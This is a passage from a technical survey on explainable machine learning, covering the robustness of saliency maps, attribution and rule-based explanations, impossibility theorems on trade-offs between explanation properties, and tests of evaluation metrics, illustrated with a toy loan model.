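The first term pulls the explanation towards the target, the second keeps all the class scores where they were, and γ sets the balance between them. A photo of a dog could get the explanation map of a cat. In one case the map showed a sentence stating that the explanation was manipulated. The experiment used 100 photos for each of six explanation methods, including integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation, on the image network VGG-16. The predicted class never changed, and the median change in the outputs was around 0.001. Three other networks gave similar results.

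These searches show what an attacker with access to the model's internals could do. They are poor evidence of how often an ordinary user would see a misleading map. The random-noise results are more relevant to that question, and they are less severe.

### Curvature and smoothing

Dombrowski and colleagues explain the effect by geometry. All inputs with the same score form a surface, like a contour line on a map, and the gradient at any point is perpendicular to it. Moving along the surface leaves the score unchanged, but the gradient turns wherever the surface bends. If n(x) is the gradient scaled to length 1, then for two points p and q on the surface

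‖n(p) − n(q)‖ ≤ λ × d(p, q),

where λ is the strongest curvature nearby and d is the distance measured along the surface. A sharp bend therefore allows a large change in the explanation over a short distance. In the model that takes the larger of x₁ and x₂, the contour lines are right-angled corners, and the explanation flips from (1, 0) to (0, 1) at the corner.

Many networks have such corners everywhere, because they are built from units called ReLUs, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Dombrowski and colleagues round the corners off by replacing each ReLU with the softplus function,

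(1/β) ln(1 + e^(βx)).

A large β gives almost the same function as a ReLU, and a smaller β gives a gentler bend. The possible change in the gradient explanation provably shrinks in proportion to β. In the experiments, lowering β to about 1 brought manipulated maps back close to the originals for all the methods tested. The network still makes its predictions with the original ReLUs, so the smoothed explanation describes a slightly different network.

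SmoothGrad's averaging over noisy copies of the input does much the same. If we add noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to x₁ and x₂ in the toy model, the average gradient is (0.53, 0.47) at (1, 0.99) and (0.47, 0.53) at (1, 1.01). The explanation moves by 0.08 between these points, compared with 1.41 without smoothing. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that SmoothGrad and a variant of LIME are Lipschitz continuous. The guarantee gets stronger with more noise and weaker for models with steep gradients. Softplus smoothing needs only one forward and backward pass through the network, while SmoothGrad needs one for each noisy copy, typically 10 to 50. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can target the smoothed explanation directly, although Dombrowski and colleagues found this much harder.

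Yeh and colleagues found that SmoothGrad cut the max-sensitivity of raw gradients from 0.86 to 0.23 on handwritten digits. For gradients multiplied by the pixel values, max-sensitivity fell from 1.16 to 0.59 on ImageNet but stayed at 1.15 on CIFAR-10, so smoothing does not always help. Infidelity did not rise in any of these cases. However, a smoothed explanation describes the model's average behaviour around an input, and whether that counts as correct depends on the question the explanation is meant to answer.

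Changing the model can also make explanations steadier. In *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020) trained networks on CIFAR-10 with a penalty on large weights, with softplus units, and with a direct penalty on curvature. Each method made the explanations steadier under random noise, and combining them worked best. *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022) trains the model to widen the gaps in importance between features, rather than to reduce curvature, so that a small shift cannot reorder them. Both approaches produce a new model that is easier to explain, so they don't help a bank explain decisions its old model has already made.

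### Erratic explanation or erratic model?

If a small change to the input causes a large change in the model's output, a correct explanation has to change too, so the experimenter must check the output before concluding that the explanation method is unstable. Checking only that the predicted class stays the same is not enough. When the account history is removed from the loan applicant's data, the score falls from 0.9 to 0.7 and the bank still approves the loan, but the explanation should no longer credit 0.2 to the account history. Agarwal and colleagues give a related example, in which a small neural network assigned the same class to all neighbours of a point, but some neighbours produced internal signals resembling those of the other class. They proposed relative representation stability to try to account for this.

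An explanation can correctly change even when the model's score stays the same. Once the savings are gone, nothing can make up for a loss of income, so the model depends more on income, and the 0.42 shift in the Shapley values reflects this.

To check whether a difference between two explanations comes from the model or the explanation method, an experimenter can apply the same alterations to the original input and its neighbour and compare how the model responds. If removing income has a different effect on each, the explanations should differ. If the model responds alike to every alteration but the explanations are far apart, the difference more likely comes from the method. The experimenter should first rerun the method on the unchanged input, since random sampling alone can change an explanation. The Lipschitz ratio is especially sensitive to this randomness because it divides the change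 in the explanation by the distance between the inputs. If two runs on one applicant differ by 0.05, a neighbour at a distance of 0.001 will give a ratio of around 50 even if the model is perfectly smooth.

A simple model is a useful control in continuity tests. On an artificial dataset with two features, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found that LIME and SHAP explanations were stable for a linear classifier but varied considerably between neighbouring inputs for a neural network. Yeh and colleagues showed theoretically that if an explanation is much more sensitive than the model around some input, its infidelity must be large somewhere nearby, which links continuity to correctness.

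Ghorbani and colleagues attribute their results to the network. A raw gradient measures how the score responds to tiny changes at one point, and it did so correctly for both the original photo and the altered one. On this view, which seems right for raw gradients, the experiments revealed erratic models. The instability is still a problem for readers of the map, who will naturally assume that the map also holds for a photo that looks identical. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola think that whether an explanation should be stable depends on its purpose. An engineer looking for faults may want to see every erratic influence, while someone studying the underlying phenomenon needs the influences that persist from one input to the next.

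Low sensitivity does not prove that an explanation is good. A method that gave every applicant the explanation "steady income" would have a sensitivity of zero, the best possible score. *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (2020) warns about constant explanations in general. A continuity score therefore needs a second test, such as scrambling the model's weights, to show that the explanation depends on the model at all.

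### Which methods score well

Agarwal and colleagues compared six attribution methods and a random control on data about German credit, bail decisions and income, with 100 test cases per dataset. No method was completely stable. SmoothGrad did best on the representation and output metrics, by 12.7% on average.

More recent results depend heavily on the type of data. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, measured average sensitivity on 100 ImageNet photos, using up to four image networks:

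| Method | Average sensitivity (lower is steadier) |
|---|---|
| Ra-NEM | 0.152 |
| IBA (three networks only) | 0.189 |
| RISE | 0.362 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.298 |
| Raw gradients | 1.332 |
| Grad-SHAP | 1.350 |

Ra-NEM, the team's own method, trains a second network to predict which pixels matter and then needs only one pass per photo. IBA restricts the information that reaches the network to find which parts it needs. The methods at the top produce smooth maps and those at the bottom rely on gradients, which fits the curvature account. Ra-NEM's maps also changed almost completely when the researchers randomised the model's weights, with a rank correlation of 0.051, so its stability doesn't come merely from ignoring the model.

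In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) tested LIME, KernelSHAP and feature ablation, which uses the drops from single deletion as its attributions. They used 32 datasets and three types of model. They made 20 slightly altered copies of each case and grouped the results into ten bands by model accuracy. The table gives the range of the band averages for cases that all the models classified correctly. The last column shows how well the attributions match the effect of changing features, where 1 is best.

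| Method | Average sensitivity | Max-sensitivity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.12 to 0.45 | 0.13 to 0.63 | −0.08 to 0.28 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.99 to 1.40 | 1.34 to 3.08 | 0.28 to 0.57 |
| Feature ablation | 0.07 to 0.64 | 0.70 to 5.89 | 0.81 to 0.94 |

LIME, the least steady method on digits in 2018, is here the steadiest in the worst case. Feature ablation had a lower average sensitivity than LIME in half of the bands, but it also had the most extreme spikes, up to 72.6 among the cases that every model got wrong. (Its high faithfulness is partly built in, because the test also works by changing features.)

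The settings probably explain much of this. LIME ran with a narrow kernel and a penalty on large weights, which together pull its weights towards zero. Weights near zero cannot move far unless the experimenter rescales them. This shrinkage would also account for LIME's poor faithfulness. KernelSHAP had only 200 samples per explanation, for datasets with 93 features on average, so part of its sensitivity is likely to be sampling error. In the most accurate band, LIME's average sensitivity (0.374) is higher than its max-sensitivity (0.344). This is impossible if both come from the same altered copies on the same scale, so small differences in these scores mean little. The results support using LIME with these settings only when steadiness matters far more than correctness.

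### Rules and thresholds

A rule such as "if income is above 30,000, approve" applies to a range of inputs. *The Shape of Explanations* (2023) describes the rules of Anchors and three similar methods as rectangles in feature space. The same rule can explain the decision for every applicant inside a rectangle, so the explanation need not change there, but it has to change abruptly at the edge.

Sometimes the jump is correct, because the model's decision changes at the same threshold. But suppose a bank approves anyone with an income above 30,000 or savings above 5,000, and an applicant has savings of 6,000. At an income of 30,001, the method may return "if income is above 30,000, approve". At 29,999 the bank still approves, but that rule no longer applies, so the explanation becomes "if savings are above 5,000, approve". An attribution could shift credit gradually from income to savings if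 the score changed gradually, but there is no rule halfway between these two.

There is also no obvious way to subtract one rule from another, so the formulas for attributions cannot be applied to rules. One substitute is to measure how much the rules for neighbouring inputs overlap. *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018) uses the Jaccard index of the features in the rules to compare repeated runs, and the same index can be used for neighbouring inputs. It ignores thresholds and their direction, which is helpful when 30,000 becomes 30,100 but misleading when "above" becomes "below". Comparing the sets of inputs that the rules apply to would detect this reversal.

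A cruder measure is to count the different rules. *Consistent Sufficient Explanations and Minimal Local Rules* (2021) made 50 noisy copies of each of 100 cases per dataset, with too little noise to change the prediction. Anchors produced an average of 10 different rules per case on the COMPAS data about reoffending, and 7 and 14 on two other datasets. The paper's own method produced between 1.1 and 1.5. But on COMPAS, Anchors also produced 7 different rules without any noise, so most of its apparent discontinuity there may come from randomness between runs.

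Neighbouring rules can also contradict each other. When Siala and colleagues checked the Anchors rules for all the validation cases in three datasets, they found conflicts for every dataset and model. Random forests had the smallest share of conflicts and logistic regressions the largest. More accurate models tended to have fewer conflicts.

The other substitute is to keep the rules fixed, change the inputs and measure fidelity again. This can expose a surrogate such as "approve if C, otherwise refuse", which has perfect fidelity only while account history coincides with income or savings. Suppose half of the bank's customers have all three features and the other half have none. Changing one feature at a time produces six new kinds of applicant, and the surrogate matches the model on only two of them.

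Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani (2020), in *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations*, build this test into the search for an explanation. Their method, ROPE, looks for the surrogate g that minimises

average over x of [ max over δ of loss( g(x + δ), f(x + δ) ) ],

where δ is a shift of the input and the loss measures the disagreement between surrogate and model. The permitted shifts are limited both in the change to any one feature and in the total change, since users usually want to know what would happen if a few details were different. If this worst-case error is at most ε, and the error is the absolute difference in outputs, then the surrogate's prediction of the effect of changing a single feature is off by at most 2ε on average. Ordinary fidelity gives no such guarantee.

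ROPE can produce weighted sums or rule sets. Lakkaraju and colleagues tested it on data from healthcare, criminal justice and education, building explanations on one group of people and checking them on another, such as patients from a different county. ROPE's explanations lost substantially less fidelity on the new group than those from LIME, SHAP and MUSE (an earlier method for explaining a whole model). Their fidelity on the original group was as high or higher. When the model being explained was itself readable, ROPE's explanations also resembled it more closely.

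Fidelity on shifted inputs measures whether an explanation remains accurate when the input changes slightly, not whether the explanation stays the same. A single rule set for the whole model is the same for every applicant, so it could pass any continuity test even if it were wrong. For rule sets, fidelity on shifted inputs is therefore the more useful of the two substitutes. For methods that produce a new rule for each case, the bank also needs to compare the rules that neighbouring applicants receive.

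## Where the properties conflict

A method can get perfect scores for continuity and consistency by giving every applicant the same explanation. Suppose it always returns 0.3 for income, 0.3 for savings and 0.2 for account history. These numbers are correct for the loan applicant with all three features. For an applicant with only a long account history, they add up to 0.8 although the score rose by only 0.2, and they include contributions from an income and savings that this person does not have. Yeh and colleagues point out that a constant explanation has the lowest possible sensitivity but is vacuous.

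Nobody would use such a method, but milder forms of the same trade-off are common. Researchers have proved several theorems about which properties can coexist. Each theorem holds only for certain models and questions, and later papers sometimes omit these conditions when they cite the result.

### Steadier explanations, larger errors

Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations*, let the user decide how much correctness to give up. Their method, POE, can choose the explanations for a whole set of inputs at once by minimising

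λ₁ × Σ ‖e(x) − t(x)‖² + λ₂ × Σ ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖².

Here t(x) is the target, usually the model's gradient at x. The first sum measures the error of the explanations, and the second measures how much they differ between inputs. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance.

If every pair of inputs counts equally, as in the main experiments, the best compromise moves each explanation the same fraction of the way towards the average explanation. In the loan example, with exact Shapley values as the target, the average explanation across the eight possible applicants is (0.225, 0.225, 0.1). Moving every explanation halfway to this average halves the jump when the first applicant loses the savings, from 0.42 to 0.21. It also changes the explanation for the applicant with only an account history from (0, 0, 0.2) to about (0.11, 0.11, 0.15), which is wrong about all three features.

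Tadesse and colleagues state that faithfulness, robustness, low complexity and smoothness (similar features get similar attributions) cannot all be optimal at once unless the model is linear. A linear model removes the conflict between faithfulness and robustness because its gradient is the same everywhere, but low complexity and smoothness can still cause conflicts. Tadesse and colleagues measure complexity by the total size of the attributions, so the simplest explanation is all zeros, which is wrong for any model that uses its inputs.

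How much faithfulness is lost by making explanations more robust also depends on the model. Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, prove that a model's robustness determines the robustness of its explanations, so a robust model has robust explanations without any loss of faithfulness. For other models, averaging the model over nearby inputs and explaining the averaged model gives strictly more robust explanations, but they may be less faithful to the original model. Tan and Tian prove that this trade-off exists for SmoothGrad and support their theory with experiments on six explanation methods and four types of network.

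Smoothing has a similar effect on explanations of retrained models. In *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, Ye and Farnia (2024) trained networks on two separate halves of ImageNet and compared their maps for the same photo. The SmoothGrad maps resembled each other more than the raw gradient maps did, but they could look quite different from the raw maps. Ye and Farnia also prove that as the smoothing noise increases, the upper limit on how much a map can depend on any one training example falls, and the upper limit on its distance from the unsmoothed map rises in proportion. The second limit can rise without the actual distance rising, so the evidence that smoothing moves the maps away from the originals comes from the experiments.

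These results all treat the raw gradient, or the unsmoothed map, as the truth. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) likewise say that smoothing methods such as GradCAM replace the network with a surrogate, which leaves an "explanation gap". Yeh and colleagues instead use infidelity, which can account for larger changes to the input, and find that moderate smoothing can improve both sensitivity and infidelity.

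Both sides can be right, for example about the model that returns the larger of x₁ and x₂. At (1, 0.99), the raw gradient is (1, 0) and the smoothed one is about (0.53, 0.47). The raw gradient exactly predicts the effect of changing either number by 0.001, while the smoothed one does not. For changes of 0.1, up or down, the mean squared error of the predictions is 0.0041 for the raw gradient and 0.0020 for the smoothed one. Smoothing therefore reduces correctness for tiny changes and improves it for changes of 0.1. An explanation smoothed so heavily that it is nearly constant would predict the effects of both sizes of change poorly.

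Smoothing may also fail to make explanations steadier. Tadesse and colleagues found that, on a cubic function, more smoothing made SmoothGrad less faithful without reducing the differences between explanations. The slope of x³ is 3x², and averaging it over noise with standard deviation σ gives 3x² + 3σ². Every explanation shifts by the same amount, so the differences between them stay the same. On an exponential function, smoothing made explanations both less faithful and less steady, because it multiplies every slope by a constant factor greater than 1.

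### Advice that has to jump

A refused applicant may care less about an accurate account of the score than about how to change it. Recourse is a change that the user can make and that improves the outcome enough. In *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) call an attribution method recourse sensitive if its attributions point towards such a change whenever one exists. They prove that, for any way of measuring what the user wants, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method can be both recourse sensitive and continuous.

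One feature is enough to illustrate the idea of the proof. Suppose the score is x², and the user wants to raise it by at least 0.5 but can change x by at most 1.

- Moving left by 1 changes the score by (x − 1)² − x² = 1 − 2x, which is enough if x is at most 0.25.
- Moving right by 1 changes it by (x + 1)² − x² = 1 + 2x, which is enough if x is at least −0.25.

Only a move to the left works below −0.25, so the attribution must be negative there, and only a move to the right works above 0.25, so it must be positive there. A continuous attribution must therefore equal zero somewhere between −0.25 and 0.25. Recourse is available in both directions in that interval, but an attribution of zero doesn't indicate either one. The full proof constructs a function with the same kind of overlap for other goals and places it along a line in a space with many features.

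The theorem assumes that the user's satisfaction depends only on the model's outputs before and after the change. It also requires features that vary continuously over a large enough range, so it does not cover the yes/no features of the loan example. It guarantees only that some problematic model exists, but Fokkema and colleagues expect the problem in most non-trivial models, because it arises whenever the regions for moving left and moving right partly overlap.

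They also prove that the conflict disappears when the approved inputs form a convex set, meaning that every point on a straight line between two approved inputs is approved too. Pointing each user to the nearest approved input is then both continuous and recourse sensitive. This condition holds for a bank that requires both an income of at least 30,000 and savings of at least 5,000, but not for one that accepts either. The second bank would approve someone with an income of 32,000 and no savings, and someone with savings of 6,000 and no income, but refuse an applicant halfway between them. For applicants it refuses, a small difference in income can determine whether the nearest approved input requires earning more or saving more.

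Fokkema and colleagues show the practical effect with a program that rejects profile pictures if the person and the background are too similar in brightness. For one rejected picture, LIME, SHAP, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients all returned a flat map. Following any of these maps would have left the contrast unchanged, although darkening the background would have helped.

Continuity can conflict with usefulness for recourse, which means showing users how to change their score, even when the explanation is correct. For the score x², SmoothGrad gives 2x, which is continuous and equals the slope at every point. At x = 0 it correctly gives a slope of zero, but this does not help a user who could raise the score by moving in either direction. Fokkema and colleagues advise prioritizing recourse over continuity when recourse is the purpose. They also reject the defence that jumps in the explanation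 occur only at rare points, because every jump affects all the users near it.

### One true reason or all of them

Correctness and consistency can conflict when several reasons are equally true. A method that picks at random between "if A, approve" and "if B, approve" gives a correct explanation either way, but it may explain the same input differently each time. Naming every reason removes the conflict but makes the explanation longer.

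The extra length can grow quickly. Suppose a bank approves anyone who meets at least five of ten conditions. An applicant who meets all ten has 252 minimal sufficient reasons, one for each way of choosing five of the ten conditions. A person could summarise them as "any five of these ten", but a method that returns only lists of conditions would have to print all 252 or choose among them. The conflict with brevity therefore depends partly on the form of explanation the method allows.

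Retraining causes a sharper conflict. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when some features are strongly correlated. A faithful ranking places a feature higher if it has a larger attribution in a model. A stable ranking is the same for every retrained model. "Complete" here means only that the ranking orders every pair of features without ties.

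The proof assumes that training can produce two models that rank a pair of correlated features in opposite orders. Suppose nearly all of the bank's past customers had either both income and savings or neither. One training run might then produce the model 0.1 + 0.6 × [A] + 0.2 × [C], and another 0.1 + 0.6 × [B] + 0.2 × [C]. A ranking without ties has to put either income or savings higher, so if the same ranking must apply to both models, it is wrong about one of them. Caraker and colleagues also checked the proof with the Lean proof assistant.

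They found unstable attributions in 68% of 77 public datasets. Their estimate of how large the effect should be is less reliable. For gradient-boosted trees, they derive that the favoured feature's attribution should be 1/(1 − ρ²) times that of its correlated partner, where ρ is the correlation. At ρ = 0.9 the factor is 5.26, but when they counted how often the trees used each feature, the ratio was between 1.30 and 2.49, depending on tree depth. The impossibility proof does not use this formula.

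Their solution, DASH, trains many models and averages the sizes of their SHAP values. In the example above, income and savings would tie at 0.3 each if the two models appeared equally often. Caraker and colleagues recommend training at least 25 models and leave the bank's deployed model unchanged. DASH is useful for studying what this type of model tends to learn from the data. Like other explanations that combine models, it is less useful to an applicant, because savings have no effect on the decision if the bank uses the first model. The theorem does not rule out a correct explanation of that one model.

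Two other requirements are compatible, though they can seem to conflict. The test that scrambles a model's weights requires the explanation to change with the weights, while implementation invariance requires models that compute the same function to get the same explanation, even if their weights differ. Scrambling normally changes the function, so the explanation should change. But a network can compute max(0, x) directly or as max(0, 2x)/2, and the explanations should match because the function is the same. If scrambling a layer happens to leave every output unchanged, an explanation of the outputs should stay the same too.

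Implementation invariance conflicts with reasoning-completeness. Implementation invariance requires the same explanation for the loan formula and the lookup table of its scores. But an explanation of the model's internal steps has to describe a calculation for the formula and a search for the table. A developer who wants to know how a network works should therefore not require implementation invariance.

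### Precise, broad or short

For rules, the main conflict is between precision, coverage and length. Four possible explanations of the loan model show what each improvement costs:

| Rules | Conditions | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| approve everyone | 0 | 100% | 75% |
| if A, approve | 1 | 50% | 100% |
| if A, approve; if B, approve | 2 | 75% | 100% |
| if A, approve; if B, approve; if neither A nor B, refuse | 4 | 100% | 100% |

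The first is the shortest and applies to everyone, but it is wrong about two of the eight applicants. The last also applies to everyone and is always right, but it is the longest. Which one is best depends on how much the reader is willing to read and how much a wrong prediction matters.

On real data, the number of extra conditions needed to make a rule fully precise varies greatly between models. The Anchors rules that Ignatiev and colleagues repaired needed about seven on the German credit data but almost none on the lending data, so someone choosing a length limit in advance cannot know how much precision the rules will lose.

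Attributions have a similar problem when they are shortened to only the largest numbers. For the first loan applicant, reporting only income and savings leaves 0.2 of the 0.8 unexplained. The two numbers are still correct Shapley values, but they no longer satisfy the completeness axiom. Spreading the missing 0.2 over them would restore the total, but neither number would then be a correct Shapley value.

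### The cost of adding up

The completeness axiom can conflict with other requirements even when the explanation includes every feature. According to Caraker and colleagues, Srinivas and Fleuret proved in 2019 that complete attributions for piecewise linear models, which include ReLU networks, cannot be weakly dependent on the input. Attributions are weakly dependent if they stay the same throughout each region where the model is linear.

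A single example shows the conflict when the axiom is in its usual form. Suppose the score is 0.1 + 0.2x for x between 0 and 2, and the baseline is x = 0. Completeness requires an attribution of 0.2 at x = 1 and 0.4 at x = 2. Weak dependence requires the same attribution at both points, because the model is linear throughout. The raw gradient is 0.2 at both points, so it satisfies weak dependence but violates completeness at x = 2.

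Reporting both the slope and the constant term, here 0.2 and 0.1, avoids the conflict because both stay the same throughout the region and together are enough to calculate the score. But this explanation describes the model in that region instead of dividing up the credit for one particular score, though each kind of explanation is correct for its own purpose.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* concerns a more practical conflict. Suppose a user wants to know whether a small increase in income would raise or lower the score, and has only the attribution to go on. The user needs a decision rule, such as "if the attribution is positive, assume that the score will rise". Let p be the rule's lowest success rate over all models in which the score rises, and q its lowest success rate over all models in which it falls. A coin toss gives p = q = 0.5, and always answering "rise" gives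 p = 1 and q = 0. The theorem proves that, for attributions that are complete and linear,

p + q ≤ 1,

so no decision rule has a better guarantee than guessing.

The reason is easiest to see with a single feature, where the completeness axiom requires the attribution to equal f(x) − f(x′). If an applicant with an income of 40,000 scores 0.5 and the baseline applicant with 20,000 scores 0.1, the attribution is 0.4, whether the score is rising or falling at 40,000. The proof generalises this by adjusting the function between the input and the baseline to construct a model with any chosen behaviour near the input and any chosen attribution.

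The theorem has two main conditions. The baseline must include values outside the range of changes that the user is asking about, and the class of possible models must be flexible enough to vary freely outside that range, as reasonably large ReLU networks can. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to linear models or to the loan model, which has yes/no features, although according to the paper a similar proof works for features with more than a few possible values. Even when both conditions hold, someone who asks only about the total difference from the baseline score gets the right answer.

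The raw gradient, wherever it exists, reliably measures how very small changes to the input affect the model's output. Complete and linear methods can still fail at this because they also depend on how the model behaves at a baseline far from the input.

The theorem is about the worst possible models, and training may produce better-behaved ones. To address this, the paper first analyses the simple family of functions axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a bell curve. For a suitable baseline, the sign of a complete and linear attribution at x = 1 differs from the sign of the slope more than a quarter of the time. The paper then tests neural networks on eight standard datasets, with ten networks per dataset and 20 test examples for each. SHAP and integrated gradients came close to random guessing, both at choosing the direction in which to change a feature and at detecting whether the model was sensitive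 to it. Raw gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but on images every method was comparable to guessing.

The theorem shows that having both completeness and linearity does not make an attribution a reliable guide to nearby changes. Later papers have misreported it. Caraker and colleagues describe it as proof that the two properties cannot coexist, and Sarpong and Commey describe it as proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. But SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy both properties.

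### No explanation fits every neighbourhood

Even without the completeness axiom, an attribution cannot always predict the effects of both single and double deletions by addition. For the first loan applicant, deleting income or savings alone does not change the model's output, but deleting both lowers it by 0.6. An attribution that matches the single deletions must give both features 0, so the two values cannot sum to 0.6, as the double deletion requires. This is why exact Shapley values, which match the double deletion, had a correlation of −1 with the drops from single deletion.

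Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju generalised this problem in 2022 with what they called a no-free-lunch theorem. They treat common methods, including LIME, SHAP and gradients, as ways of fitting a simple function to the model. The methods differ in their neighbourhood, the set of altered inputs on which the simple function should match the model. If the model is not a simple function of that kind, an explanation that fits well on one neighbourhood will fit badly on some other, so no method can be best on all of them.

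Sarpong and Commey conclude from this work that choosing a method means choosing which axioms to keep. This choice need not be arbitrary. For example, an applicant who might lose a job but has secure savings needs an explanation that is accurate for the loss of income alone. It may still serve this applicant well even if it is inaccurate for other changes.

### Ways out

The most direct way out is to ask a narrower question. These four questions about the first loan applicant have different answers, but the answers do not contradict each other:

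| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Which single loss would lower the score? | account history, by 0.2 |
| Which smallest set of losses could lead to a refusal? | income and savings together |
| What is enough to guarantee approval? | income, or savings |
| What does each feature add on average, over all orders of switching from the baseline? | 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2 |

Shanklin and colleagues propose making such questions precise by having the evaluator specify which inputs to compare, what response by the model would support the explanation, and how to combine the results. In their view, the word "faithful" leaves these choices open, and two metrics can disagree because they make the choices differently. The evaluator then has to justify the choices by the purpose of the explanation. This prevents someone from picking the metric on which a favoured method does best, though several specifications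 may remain defensible.

If the question is narrow enough, the user may not need an attribution. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* recommends running the model on many altered inputs and observing the outputs. Its experiments established the right answers this way, by changing one feature in 20 small steps around each input. A bank could use the same method to answer an applicant's question about income with 20 runs of the model. The number of runs rises quickly for questions about combinations of features. With 30 features and 20 values for each, testing every pair would take 174,000 runs per applicant.

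When several answers are equally good, a method can return all of them as a set, which Fokkema and colleagues suggest as a way around their theorem. With the score x², the method would return "left" below −0.25, "left or right" from −0.25 to 0.25, and "right" above that. Users just below and just above −0.25 would both get "left" as an option, so a small change of input adds or removes an option but never reverses the advice. Giving the loan applicant both {A} and {B} works the same way, and the ties that DASH reports serve a similar purpose for retrained models. In each case, the explanation becomes longer or less decisive.

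The third way to avoid these conflicts is to use a model that is simple by design. In a linear model, gradients are the same everywhere and each feature's effect doesn't depend on the others, so most of the conflicts about continuity, neighbourhoods and adding up disappear. Fokkema and colleagues consider it unworkable to allow only models that are linear in the original features, because adding the square of a feature can bring the conflict back.

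A linear model is easy to explain correctly, but its explanation can still change completely when it is retrained. Caraker and colleagues give the example of the lasso, a form of linear regression that sets many weights to zero. When features are strongly correlated, the lasso tends to keep one and discard the rest, and a small change in the data can alter which one it keeps.

A less restrictive option, which Fokkema and colleagues also discuss, is to explain the model in terms of new features in which it is linear. If D stands for "has income or savings", the loan formula becomes

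score = 0.1 + 0.6 × [D] + 0.2 × [C].

For the first applicant, the Shapley values are now 0.6 for D and 0.2 for C, which equal the drops from single deletion. They also stay the same if the applicant spends the savings, because the income still satisfies D. The new explanation no longer shows how income and savings combine, so the reader has to learn that from the definition of D, which is four words long. For a large neural network, someone would first have to find features that make the model linear, and then explain each of them in terms the applicant understands.

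## Testing the metrics themselves

A deletion test can show that one explanation method is more correct than another only if the test measures correctness. Psychologists have the same problem with questionnaires. They call an instrument reliable if it gives consistent results, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Counting the features in an explanation is reliable because it gives the same result every time, but it isn't a valid measure of correctness. Validity is hard to test without knowing the right explanation, so researchers mostly test reliability, which a valid metric must also have.

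### Do metrics of one property agree?

Metrics that all measure correctness should rank explanation methods in much the same order. In *DocXEval*, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) checked this for models that read documents such as letters, forms and receipts. They applied 13 explanation methods to four models and eight datasets, scored the explanations with 17 metrics, and calculated the rank correlations between metrics.

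Five metrics of correctness correlated strongly with one another: AOPC, faithfulness correlation, sufficiency, faithfulness estimation (which compares attributions with the drops in score as features are removed), and the area between two deletion curves (one removes the most important features first, the other the least important). Sensitivity-n, which removes random sets of features, had correlations of about 0.5 to 0.65 with other metrics. Infidelity and monotonicity did not correlate with any of the others.

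The raw scores explain both failures. Monotonicity gives a 1 if the model's score moves steadily in one direction as features change in order of importance, and a 0 otherwise. A little noise at any step breaks the pattern, so most explanations got a 0. Infidelity gave almost the same score to every method except the two based on attention weights. A ranking of nearly equal numbers is mostly arbitrary, so it can't be expected to match any other. Saifullah and colleagues conclude that neither metric is suitable for these models.

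For infidelity, that conclusion applies only to the version tested, which added noise directly to the model's inputs. The other correctness metrics replaced whole words or image patches with fixed values. Infidelity depends heavily on how it changes the inputs, so a version that removed words might have produced different results.

The agreement among the other five metrics is also weaker evidence than it appears. They all used the same replacement values, so an unsuitable value could distort all their scores in the same way. The attribution methods that need replacement values also used these values. This favours occlusion and feature ablation, which score a feature by replacing it and recording the drop in the model's output. These two methods did much better than the rest on faithfulness estimation.

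The number of features removed at a time mattered less than one might expect from the loan example. Removing 20%, 40% or 60% of a document's features gave very similar rankings of the methods.

Pereira and colleagues applied two metrics of correctness to tabular data and got conflicting results. For correctly classified cases, KernelSHAP beat LIME on faithfulness estimation in all ten accuracy bands. But LIME did better in eight of the ten on selectivity, which measures how far the model's output falls as features are removed in ranked order.

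However, the average selectivity of LIME, KernelSHAP and feature ablation never differed by more than 0.041 within a band, while the averages ranged from 0.28 to 0.64 across bands. Selectivity therefore depended far more on the dataset and model than on the explanation method. A selectivity of 0.3 on one dataset and 0.6 on another would not show that the first explanations were better.

### Reliability tests from psychology

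Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, adapted the reliability tests that psychologists use. They treat each image as an examiner who grades the same set of explanation methods, with the metric as the grading scheme. They then check three things:

- Inter-rater reliability is the extent to which different images rank the methods alike.
- Inter-method reliability is the extent to which the scores of different methods rise and fall together from image to image.
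- Internal consistency is the extent to which two metrics of the same property give high scores to the same explanations.

Correlations measure the last two. For inter-rater reliability, the researchers use Krippendorff's alpha,

α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance.

It is 1 if the methods rank in the same order on every image and 0 if the rankings are random. It is 0.5 if the rankings differ between images half as much as chance would predict.

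The experiment used one network trained on CIFAR-10, four attribution methods, and an edge detector for comparison. It tested AOPC and the correlation from single deletion, replacing pixels with either the average colour or random colours. The metrics could be unreliable, their results depended on details such as the replacement colour, and they did not appear to measure the same thing. Because the experiment used only one network, it can't show how common these problems are.

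Tomsett and colleagues also distinguish between scoring an explanation method and scoring a single explanation. If a metric is noisy, averaging over thousands of images can still give a steady comparison of two methods. But a bank checking whether one applicant's explanation is correct has only that applicant's score, so it can't average out the noise.

Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues applied similar tests to uncertainty attributions in *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026). These attributions show which features make a model unsure of its output, rather than which raise the score. The method runs a network many times with random parts switched off, computes an attribution for each run, and uses the variance of each feature's attribution across runs as that feature's share of the uncertainty.

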